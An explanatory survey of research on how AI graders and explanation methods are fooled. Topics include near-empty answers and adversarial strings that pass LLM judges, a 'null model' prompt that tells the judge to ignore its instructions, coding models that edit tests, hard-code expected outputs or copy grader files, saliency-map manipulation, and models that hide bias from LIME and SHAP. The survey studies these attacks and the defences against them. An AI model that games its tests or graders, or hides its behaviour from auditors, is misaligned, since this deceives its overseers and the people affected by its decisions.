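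Developers often try to contain such errors by penalising a model for drifting from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that this does not rule out the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one answer earns a million points by mistake. A model that gives this answer once in 100,000 replies raises its average reward by 10. Because its other 99,999 replies stay the same, the penalty barely increases.

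The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled seemed to have light tails, though one test was ambiguous. Their reassuring result for light tails also assumes that error is independent of quality, which they doubt holds in practice. A cap on the reward prevents the runaway case. A yes/no judge has such a cap, since it gives 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, but training can still go badly wrong if the judge approves an empty answer.

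### Answers with nothing in them

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on 30,000 questions. The judge, a much larger model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It replied with only "Thought Process:" to 94% of them, and most of the remaining replies were variants of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct.

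Zhao and colleagues then tested ten near-empty answers on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the complete answer to every question in five test sets and counted the false positives, meaning the times a judge accepted it as correct.

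The table gives the false positive rate in per cent, averaged over the ten answers. The first two test sets cover general subjects, and the other three range from primary-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition mathematics (AIME). The last column shows the highest rate for any single answer on any test set.

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
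| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

Newer models have replaced all the commercial judges in the table, so these rates describe the judges of 2025. The unevenness of the rates still matters, because a judge that passes a check in one subject may fail in another. Claude 4 Sonnet almost never accepted a near-empty answer on the multi-subject questions, yet it approved a blank space on 57.7% of the MATH problems.

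Using a larger judge did not help either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low false positive rates and agreed well with GPT-4o, while the 32- and 72-billion models were easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself and then compare the reference with its own solution, ignoring the answer it should be grading. When they tested this by deleting the question from the judge's prompt, the false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is at best partial. Deleting the question also has a drawback, because judges often need it to tell whether two open-ended answers mean the same thing.

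Blocking the ten known strings would achieve little, because other strings work too. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million sentences and words for phrases similar to their English ones. One that they found, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K questions.

To address this, they retrained the judge on 160,000 graded answers from earlier work and 20,000 answers that they had cut off after the first sentence, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average…". They labelled all the shortened answers "No" and kept the ten test strings out of the training data. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge, Master-RM-7B, had an average false positive rate of 0.1%.

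Much of this result came from the original 160,000 examples, though. A judge trained on those alone already averaged 1.1%, with a worst case of 11.5%. The extra examples closed most of the remaining gap and only slightly reduced agreement with human graders, from 0.91 to 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Letting the judge supply the attack

The ten strings came from one failed training run and some guesswork. Li and colleagues automated the search with a program called AdvJudge-Zero. It gives a judge model a question and the start of a solution, then collects continuations of up to seven tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It inserts each one into the full grading prompt and keeps those that change the verdict from "No" to "Yes".

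AdvJudge-Zero's strings are plausible text that a model in training could produce by chance, whereas older automated attacks produce gibberish that no model would write unprompted. On GSM8K questions where a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge had correctly marked the answer wrong, replacing that answer with the single word "Okay," made the judge accept it 87% of the time.

Li and colleagues ran the search on six general-purpose judges and four test sets, for 24 combinations. In 22 of them, the judge approved at least one replacement string for more than 90% of rejected answers. This figure is an upper limit because only one string from a large pool had to work. The pool for one judge on MATH had 936 strings. A typical string on its own worked about 30% of the time.

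A cheat would more likely add a string to a wrong answer than replace the answer with it. When strings were added to wrong answers, the average false positive rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. Master-RM approved none of these answers. Replacing the whole answer still fooled it in 2% to 10% of cases, so its near-zero rate in the earlier study depended partly on which strings Zhao and colleagues had tried.

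Filtering out suspicious text helped much only where the judge's weakness was formatting. Many of the strings that fooled Omni-Judge imitated the hidden markers that separate turns in a chat. Removing strings with such markers or other telltale words cut its false positive rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. The same filter reduced the Qwen3 judge's rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words fooled it too.

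Retraining on the discovered strings worked better, but the result depended heavily on which strings were used. For the Qwen3 judge, a random selection cut false positives on unfamiliar strings from 98.3% to 0.4%, and the judge still accepted 99.9% of correct answers. For Omni-Judge, a random selection didn't help, and the rate went from 30.4% to 32.3%. Li and colleagues then sorted the strings into nine types and gave each type equal weight, which brought the rate down to 10%. Using more strings could also make the results worse. Ten varied strings gave a rate of 4%, but 50 strings, most of them from two types, gave 99.9%.

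They also checked whether a hardened judge prevents the kind of collapse Zhao and colleagues saw. They trained a very small model on 500 MATH problems, ten times with the original Qwen3 judge and ten times with the hardened one. Each run produced 8,000 answers and counted as collapsed if the judge wrongly approved 200 or more.

| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
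| Average wrong approvals per run | 655 | 42 |
| Share of approved answers that were right | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Share of all answers that were right | 15.4% | 19.0% |

On GSM8K, collapsed runs fell from three in ten to none. Across both test sets, 88% of the original judge's wrong approvals were for completely empty answers. The model in training had found this exploit on its own, and retraining the judge on other strings mostly stopped it from approving empty answers.

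A low error rate on known attacks is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train on. A judge called General-Verifier resisted almost all of AdvJudge-Zero's strings, with false positive rates below 4% on every test set. But when Li and colleagues used it to supply rewards in a control experiment, all five training runs collapsed. The model being trained learned to give unfinished solutions, and the judge made up the missing answer and approved it.

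### The constant-answer attack of 2024

Before automated judges became common in training, people worried mostly about leaderboards. Three popular chatbot tests, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench, used GPT-4 to grade answers because human votes took weeks to collect, and a high rank was good publicity. Zheng and colleagues submitted a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text.

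Constant answers containing praise for their own accuracy or a request for a high rating won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The null model's successful text exploited the layout of AlpacaEval's grading prompt, which listed the question and two competing answers in labelled fields. The text imitated the end of its own field, then added an instruction for the judge to ignore everything above and a fake question ("Output nothing") with two empty answers. GPT-4 tended to choose the first of two identical blanks, and the text labelled them so that this choice favoured the null model. Hidden instructions in papers and CVs (see the section on documented cases) rely on a similar confusion between the text to be graded and the instructions for grading it.

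This text alone had a win rate of 76.8% on AlpacaEval, after correction for answer length. Zheng and colleagues then used random search on a handful of public questions to improve a string of nonsense, which they added to the front of the text. With this addition, the results rose above the best verified entries on all three tests.

| Test | Null model | Best verified entry, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
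| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-corrected win rate) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Keeping the test questions private would not have helped, since the search never used them. Hiding the grading prompt and publishing only paraphrases of it also failed in a trial with a Llama judge, where text that Zheng and colleagues had tuned on paraphrases won 92.1% of comparisons under the real prompt. A filter for unnatural text, set loosely enough to admit all of GPT-4's own answers, also admitted the version that scored 76.8%.

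The judge in these experiments was a GPT-4 model from November 2023, so the results are dated. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that developers now train and evaluate coding models mostly by running their code against hidden tests. Flattery and fake prompts have no effect on a program that checks whether code works, but models have found other ways to pass the tests.

### When the objective is a test suite

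A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. It is still a proxy, because a program can pass every test without doing what the user asked.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models cheat on programming tasks. They changed the tests in existing tasks to contradict the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating, and the pass rate showed how often it cheated. If the correct output was 4, for example, an altered test might require 5. They told the models to follow the instructions, and to stop and report any faulty test.

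SWE-bench is a set of real repair jobs in large software projects. In a version where one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks. When the tests contradicted each other, it cheated on 54%. On LiveCodeBench, which consists of short, self-contained puzzles, it cheated on only 2.9% of tasks when one value was wrong. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected value, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

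These rates come from impossible tasks, which people seldom set on purpose. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead used tasks that had both an honest solution and a shortcut. In one, a model had to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file that the grading program used, copied the answers from it and finished in two. Across 13 models, the rate of such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In 72% of the exploits, the model explicitly justified the shortcut in its written reasoning, often presenting it as ordinary problem-solving.

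Training on automatic rewards may cause this. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same design and initial training, but only R1-Zero went straight from there to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero. Thaman points out that the two models differ in their whole later training process, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

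*Countdown-Code* (2026) follows the same models through training and shows gaming carrying over to tasks outside the training environment. On HumanEval, a separate programming test, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from gaming 4% of problems to 41% after training on example solutions and then reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B gamed 3% after training on the examples and 17% after reinforcement learning.

Models can also learn an exploit within a single session. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten rounds of the word game Wordle with the solution hidden somewhere they could find it. They often took several rounds to find it, and after using it once they were much more likely to use it again.

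In the most recent of these studies, Gui chose 20 hard repair tasks from three large open-source projects, deleted every trace of the later fix and cut off the internet. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, first in the project's history and then across the whole disk. The searches were concentrated on the hardest tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged search was on a task that involved inspecting installed software. Gui believes the models learned to do this in training environments that did leak answers. That would fit the evidence, but the study did not examine how the models were trained.

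These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be combined into one overall rate of cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, makes this point and says a sound report should state what counts as one case, whether the model could see the tests or the scoring code, how many runs there were, who decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues once the loophole is closed.

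### What the defences achieve

Retraining a judge on known attacks takes few resources and barely reduced accuracy on normal answers in the experiments above. Its weakness is that the training may not cover every attack, as the results for Omni-Judge and General-Verifier showed in different ways.

Adding more judges sounds like a natural safeguard, since a trick that fools one may not fool another. It would work well if their mistakes were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth depends on the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors:

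$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}.$$

With nine judges and a measured correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall from independence. A panel therefore requires nine times as many queries for little or no gain over its best member, although identifying that member requires human labels.

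Kohli studied ordinary mistakes, not attacks. The closest evidence on attacks comes from Zhao and colleagues, who asked a single judge to reason step by step, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. The average false positive rate for near-empty answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9% when Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% with Qwen2.5-7B.

The judges that approved "Solution" and blank spaces all had the correct answer, so supplying a reference answer is not enough to prevent such errors. A fixed program that compares answers with the reference avoids this weakness, but such programs fail to recognise many correct answers in unfamiliar forms. On a public test of answer-checking, the program math-verify was right 67% of the time, compared with 94% for Master-RM-7B.

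For code, developers can change what the model sees and what it can do. The figures below are from Zhong and colleagues, except the last row, which is from Thaman.

| Change | Effect on cheating | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to stop if a test looks wrong | GPT-5: 92% to 1% on LiveCodeBench; a similar change took it from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench | No significant loss on normal LiveCodeBench tasks |
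| Hide the tests | Close to zero | Fewer honest solutions |
| Make the tests read-only | Stops edits to the tests, but not special-casing | Little loss of honest solutions |
| Allow one attempt instead of up to ten | 38% to 33%, average of all models | Honest pass rate falls from 83% to 80% |
| Let the model flag a task for a human and quit | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12%; much less for Claude Opus 4.1 | Small loss of honest solutions; a person must review the flags |
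| Harden the environment, for example by removing the grader's files | Down 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% | No loss of task success |

Hiding the tests and removing the grader's files work for any model because they remove the opportunity to cheat. The instructions and the option to quit work only if the model cooperates, which explains why the results vary so much between models and tasks. Good behaviour on easy tasks also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on hard ones. Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on the standard tasks had higher exploit rates on harder versions.

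Developers can also have a second language model read the transcripts and look for cheating. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, such monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the short LiveCodeBench puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where the tested models cheated far more often.

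## Altering an input so that its explanation changes

The attacks described so far target a score. With a barely visible change to an input, an attacker can also replace the explanation without changing the prediction. Most research on this concerns image classifiers and their saliency maps.

### The first attacks

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used 512 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images, all of which a network called SqueezeNet classified correctly. They let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and compared the 1,000 most important pixels before and after. They tested three explanation methods: the plain gradient map, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral reference image to the actual image) and DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activity with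 its activity on a reference image).

Random noise alone changed the maps from all three methods. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly added or subtracted 8 from every pixel, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, although the overall shape of the maps mostly survived. Deliberate attacks changed the maps far more, again without changing any predicted label. One attack moved the centre of the map as far as possible from its original position. Another moved the highlighted area to a chosen spot, so that for a photo correctly labelled "trailer truck" the map highlighted a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

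Altering an image can also change the results of influence functions, which explain a prediction by listing the training images that affected it most. In a test on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after the pictures were altered. For one sunflower, the list changed from yellow flowers to pink and red roses.

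Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole explanation map. In their opening example, the map spells out "this explanation was manipulated". They attacked 100 ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods on the VGG-16 network, and the altered images produced maps that closely resembled the chosen maps. The predicted class never changed, and the network's output typically moved by about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

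### How the search works

Dombrowski and colleagues search for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \lVert e(f,x') - e^{*}\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the distance between the altered image's map and the target map $e^{*}$. The second is the change in the network's output, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily that change counts. The search goes as follows:

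1. Choose a target map, such as the saliency map of a cat photo for an attack on a dog photo.
2. Start with $x' = x$ and compute the loss.
3. Work out how the loss would change with each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers it.
4. Bring any pixel that has left the valid range back to the nearest valid value.
5. Recompute the loss and repeat, about 1,500 times for gradient maps.

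Step 3 runs into a problem. A gradient map consists of first derivatives, so predicting how it will change takes second derivatives. Many image networks are built from ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Its graph is two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero and gives the search no direction. Both teams therefore replaced ReLU during the search with

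$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr),$$

a smooth curve that gets closer to ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The finished images also worked on the original ReLU networks.

### Why the output can stay level while the gradient turns

Take an image with only two pixels, and a model whose output is the brightness of the brighter one:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

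For the image (0.51, 0.50), the output is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map assigns all the importance to the first pixel. Moving the image by only 0.014, to (0.50, 0.51), leaves the output at 0.51 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), so the map assigns all the importance to the second pixel.

On a graph, the points where the output equals 0.51 form two straight edges that meet at a right angle. The gradient is perpendicular to each edge, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states the general rule that a ReLU network's prediction is piecewise linear and its gradient map is piecewise constant. The map jumps at a corner, while the prediction changes gradually.

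Replacing ReLU with softplus rounds the corner:

| Version of the model | Gradient at (0.51, 0.50) | Gradient at (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) |

For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how far the map can change between two nearby inputs with the same output. If $n(x)$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

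$$\lVert n(x) - n(x')\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x,x') \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(x,x').$$

Here $d$ is the length of the shortest path from $x$ to $x'$ along the surface of equal output, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of that surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. In words, the explanation can change by no more than the largest curvature times the distance travelled. In the two-pixel model, the largest curvature is about 0.71β. With β = 1, a move of 0.014 can turn the gradient by at most 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. As β grows towards the ReLU case, the limit grows with it and no longer gives any protection.

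Maps can also be easier to change when the input has more pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a simple model that applies one curved function to a weighted sum of the inputs, with the weights scaled to length 1. If every pixel moves by the same small amount, in whichever direction changes the map most, the relative change in the map is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum can be as large as the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 55 for the 3,072 values in a small CIFAR-10 image and 388 for the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 maps were harder to change than ImageNet maps.

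A linear model, such as the loan formula, is immune because its gradient is the same everywhere.

The gradient maps in these attacks are also correct, as Ghorbani and colleagues point out. At (0.51, 0.50), the output depends only on the first pixel. The weaknesses are that the network's sensitivities change abruptly and that users read a map of one exact point as the reason for a decision.

### Changing the prediction behind a reassuring explanation

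An attacker who wants a wrong prediction may expect somebody to check the explanation. The second term of the loss must then reward a chosen wrong class $y'$, and the target $e^{*}$ becomes an explanation that fits the correct class:

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = D\bigl(e(f,x'),\, e^{*}\bigr) + \lambda\,\ell\bigl(f(x'), y'\bigr).$$

$D$ measures the mismatch between explanations, and $\ell$ is small when the model predicts $y'$. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) carried out this attack on classifiers for signals such as heart recordings (ECGs). A plausible explanation usually highlights one short stretch of the signal. Ordinary attacks change almost every point a little, and Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this spreads importance over the whole signal. Their attack, TSEF, first finds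 a few short stretches that affect both the prediction and the explanation, then strengthens or weakens particular frequencies within them.

The table compares TSEF with PGD, a standard attack that ignores the explanation. Both attacks could change each point by up to a tenth of the signal's range. Success is the share of signals that the classifier assigned to the chosen wrong class. Match runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the explanation picks out the reference stretch. TimeX++ generated the explanations, and the first three datasets are synthetic.

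| Dataset | Match after random noise | PGD success | PGD match | TSEF success | TSEF match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 0.79 | 84.6% | 0.26 | 84.8% | 0.85 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.47 | 50.2% | 0.47 | 56.8% | 0.58 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.45 | 74.5% | 0.48 | 78.9% | 0.66 |
| ECG | 0.64 | 94.6% | 0.64 | 95.1% | 0.71 |

On LowVar, a reviewer who checked explanations would have had a good chance of noticing the ordinary attack, PGD, and almost no chance of noticing TSEF. On the other three datasets, the check was weak even against PGD, which left the explanation about as close to the reference as random noise did, even though random noise rarely changed the prediction to the chosen class. A stable explanation is therefore poor evidence that nobody has tampered with a signal, even if the attacker ignored explanations.

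The 2026 evidence on models that combine images and text concerns the original attack, which changes the explanation but keeps the prediction. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. The explanation is a heatmap of how similar each patch of an image is to a text. In one example, CLIP still labeled the altered photo "bench," but the heatmap's highlighted area moved to the background.

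The average effect was smaller than these examples suggest. Class probabilities changed by at most 0.004. Across three versions of CLIP, the reported overlaps imply that 62% to 71% of the most relevant patches stayed the same on the ImageNet dataset, and 84% to 93% on Flickr30k. The paper attributes the shift to the part of the loss that targets the heatmap. But in its results table, the attack moved the heatmap slightly more without that part (an overlap score of 0.72, against 0.79 for the full attack).

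A concept bottleneck model scores an image for concepts that people can name, such as "curved beak", and computes the label from those scores alone, so the scores also serve as its explanation. An attacker who wants a different label has to change the scores, which makes the explanation support the wrong label. A reviewer who reads only the concepts will find them consistent with the label, but one who also looks at the image may notice that the beak is the wrong shape.

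Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculated the smallest change in concept scores that would do this. If the correct class $y$ leads the wrong class $t$ by $m$ points, and the classifier gives the concepts weights $w_y$ and $w_t$, the change that brings the two classes level is

$$\delta = \frac{m\,(w_t - w_y)}{\lVert w_t - w_y\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose a model scores "hawk" 1 point above "crane". Each unit added to the "straight beak" score closes the gap by 2 points, and each unit added to "long legs" closes it by 1. The smallest change that closes the gap raises "straight beak" by 0.4 and "long legs" by 0.2, which has a length of 0.45. For a model trained on 15 bird species and 312 concepts, Sridhar reports a minimum of 0.46. But this calculation changes the concept scores directly. The paper's theory gives a lower limit on the pixel change needed to produce a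 given change in scores, but it does not show that an invisible pixel change can do so.

Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a training term that rewards a larger minimum change. The paper reports that it raised the minimum from 0.46 to over 4,200, with accuracy within 2.2% of the original. The larger figure cannot be a true minimum. Giving one bird the concept scores of another that the model labels differently would always change its label, and because each score lies between 0 and 1, the two birds' scores are at most √312, or about 17.7, apart.

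### Smoothing the explanation

Since the maps are correct gradients, a defender can either base the explanation on something less sensitive than the gradient at one point or train a network whose gradient changes more slowly. Smoothing takes the first approach and does not change the network's predictions.

Dombrowski and colleagues compute the explanation on a copy of the network smoothed with softplus activations (β around 1). This restored the original map for images altered to fool the unsmoothed method. They then tested attacks that included the smoothed map in their loss. In 100 such attacks per method, the resulting maps resembled the target less closely than in attacks on the unsmoothed method, and the changes to the images were at least as visible. These results support the claim that smoothing makes an attack harder. They don't show how often attacks still succeed, because the paper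 plots similarity without setting a cut-off for success.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of $N$ noisy copies of the image:

$$e(f,x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_i).$$

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) explains that a gradient can fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, so the average of nearby gradients is more meaningful than any single one. Dombrowski and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients in this way, protected about as well as softplus smoothing. But SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 copies of each image, while softplus smoothing needs only one pass through the network and back.

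Either kind of smoothing can blur real detail. For the two-pixel image (0.9, 0.1), a small change to the second pixel has no effect on the output, yet the smoothed map with β = 1 gives that pixel 31% of the importance. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measured this trade-off on handwritten digits. As the radius of SmoothGrad's noise grew from 0.1 to 2.0, the maps became steadily less sensitive to changes in the image, while their error as explanations first fell and then rose. Moderate smoothing therefore reduced both sensitivity and error.

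Some smoothing methods come with a mathematical guarantee. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) proved one for a form of SmoothGrad that keeps the maps sparse. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) also attacked smoothed maps directly. Smoothing helped on ordinarily trained networks, though not in every case, and made little difference on networks trained to resist such attacks. Ajalloeian and Moosavi found that smoothed explanations mainly resist attacks that add a small number to each pixel, and that combining these additions with other kinds of change could still manipulate the map.

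*Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proposes another defense, averaging several explanation methods, on the hypothesis that an attack on one method carries over poorly to others. It also considers an attacker who knows the exact mixture and can include the averaged map in the attack's loss. As with panels of automated judges, the benefit depends on the methods failing in different ways.

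### Training a steadier network

In a follow-up, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, changed the network itself. They proved a simpler limit that also covers small changes in the output:

$$\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x')\rVert \le H^{*} L.$$

$L$ is the length of a path between the two inputs, and $H^{*}$ is an upper limit on the size of the network's second derivatives. To reduce $H^{*}$, the researchers penalised large weights (weight decay), trained with softplus in place of ReLU, and added a penalty on the second derivatives.

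They tested this by adding random noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and correlating the maps before and after:

| Explanation method | Ordinary network | Network with all three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The last two methods are steadier to begin with because they change the rules for passing signals back through the network. Moderate weight decay did not reduce accuracy. Networks trained without it never reached 86.5% accuracy, while the best network reached 88%. Strong weight decay, a very small β and a heavy penalty on second derivatives each reduced accuracy.

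Random noise is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack. The proof applies to any small change, so the measures should also help against attacks, but these correlations do not show how much.

### What the attacker needs, and who would bother

The first attacks need the network's weights, because the search computes gradients through the whole model. Wang and colleagues likewise assume full knowledge of the classifier and the explanation method. Babadi and Karimipour call their attack "grey-box", but it also needs gradients. Anyone can compute CLIP's gradients, because its weights are public.

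Later attacks need less access to the model. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents AttaXAI, which works by querying the model repeatedly. With most settings on a VGG network, it made an altered image's explanation match the target map almost perfectly for four of five explanation methods. The fifth, guided backpropagation, was about ten times more robust.

The attack in *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) requires only the model's predictions and explanations, plus a collection of other images. The attacker finds the class that the model ranks second for the original image, then picks the image that the model assigns to that class most confidently. The attacker then blends that image's most important pixels faintly into the original, in a single step. With a 3% blend of the top 5% of pixels, the gradient maps of ViT-B16 changed by 41%, compared with 18% for random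 noise. On ResNet-18, the attack changed the maps by 41% and noise changed them by 35%, so the attack had little more effect than noise. The attacker also can't control what the new map shows.

The motive to alter an input belongs mostly to people who supply it or can access it in transit. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a credit applicant who alters the input to make a refusal seem based on a forbidden feature, such as sex, and then contests the refusal. This would be hard with a form of three numbers, where any change is obvious, but easier with a scanned document or thousands of phone records. In medicine, Ghorbani and colleagues warn that a shifted map could lead to a biopsy in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues' attack suits someone who wants a false result to get past a human reviewer, such as a patient who would gain from a particular diagnosis. A provider has little use for these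 methods because it can change the model instead.

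## Building a biased model whose explanations look fair

A provider can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but appears fair whenever someone tests it with an explanation method. This works because LIME, SHAP and several other methods query the model on unrealistic copies of real records. A program can learn to recognise these copies, much as the engine software in the section on documented cases recognised an emissions test.

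### Two rules and a detector

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, combined two decision rules in one model:

$$a(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased rule that the provider wants to use, and $\psi$ is a harmless one. The provider lets customers and regulators query the model but not read its code. It builds the model as follows:

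1. Collect real records like those the model will receive.
2. Make altered copies in the way the explanation method would. For LIME, add random noise to every feature. For SHAP, overwrite a random selection of features with values from typical records.
3. Train a detector to tell the real records from the copies. Slack and colleagues used a random forest of 100 decision trees.
4. Write a harmless rule that depends only on a decoy, a feature unrelated to race or gender.
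5. Answer each query with the biased rule if the detector judges the record real, and with the harmless rule if not.

They tested this on three datasets. COMPAS holds criminal histories and risk scores for 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 U.S. communities, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants. The biased rule used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. The decoys were one or two invented features, except in German Credit, where the decoy was the loan rate as a percentage of income.

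When Slack and colleagues explained the biased rule on its own, both methods identified race or gender as the most important feature. The table shows the results on held-out records after they added the harmless rule.

| Dataset | Decoys | LIME: decoy ranked first | SHAP: race or gender still ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 | 100% | 16% |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| German Credit | 1 | 91% | 15% |
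| COMPAS | 2 | Nearly all | 33% |
| Communities and Crime | 2 | Nearly all | 29% |

Race or gender still ranked second or third in some of LIME's explanations, but only about as often as features the model never used. When the attack used two decoys, they filled the first two places, so race could rank third at best. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack. Afterwards, the coefficient was zero for race and 0.42 for the decoy.

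SHAP was harder to fool, partly because its attributions must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. When no single feature accounts for that gap, SHAP divides it among several, which may include race. The models built to fool LIME matched the biased rule on every held-out record, while those built to fool SHAP matched it on 91% of records in COMPAS, 80% in German Credit and 75% in Communities and Crime. In the remaining cases, the detector had mistaken a real record for an altered copy, so the model applied the harmless rule to it.

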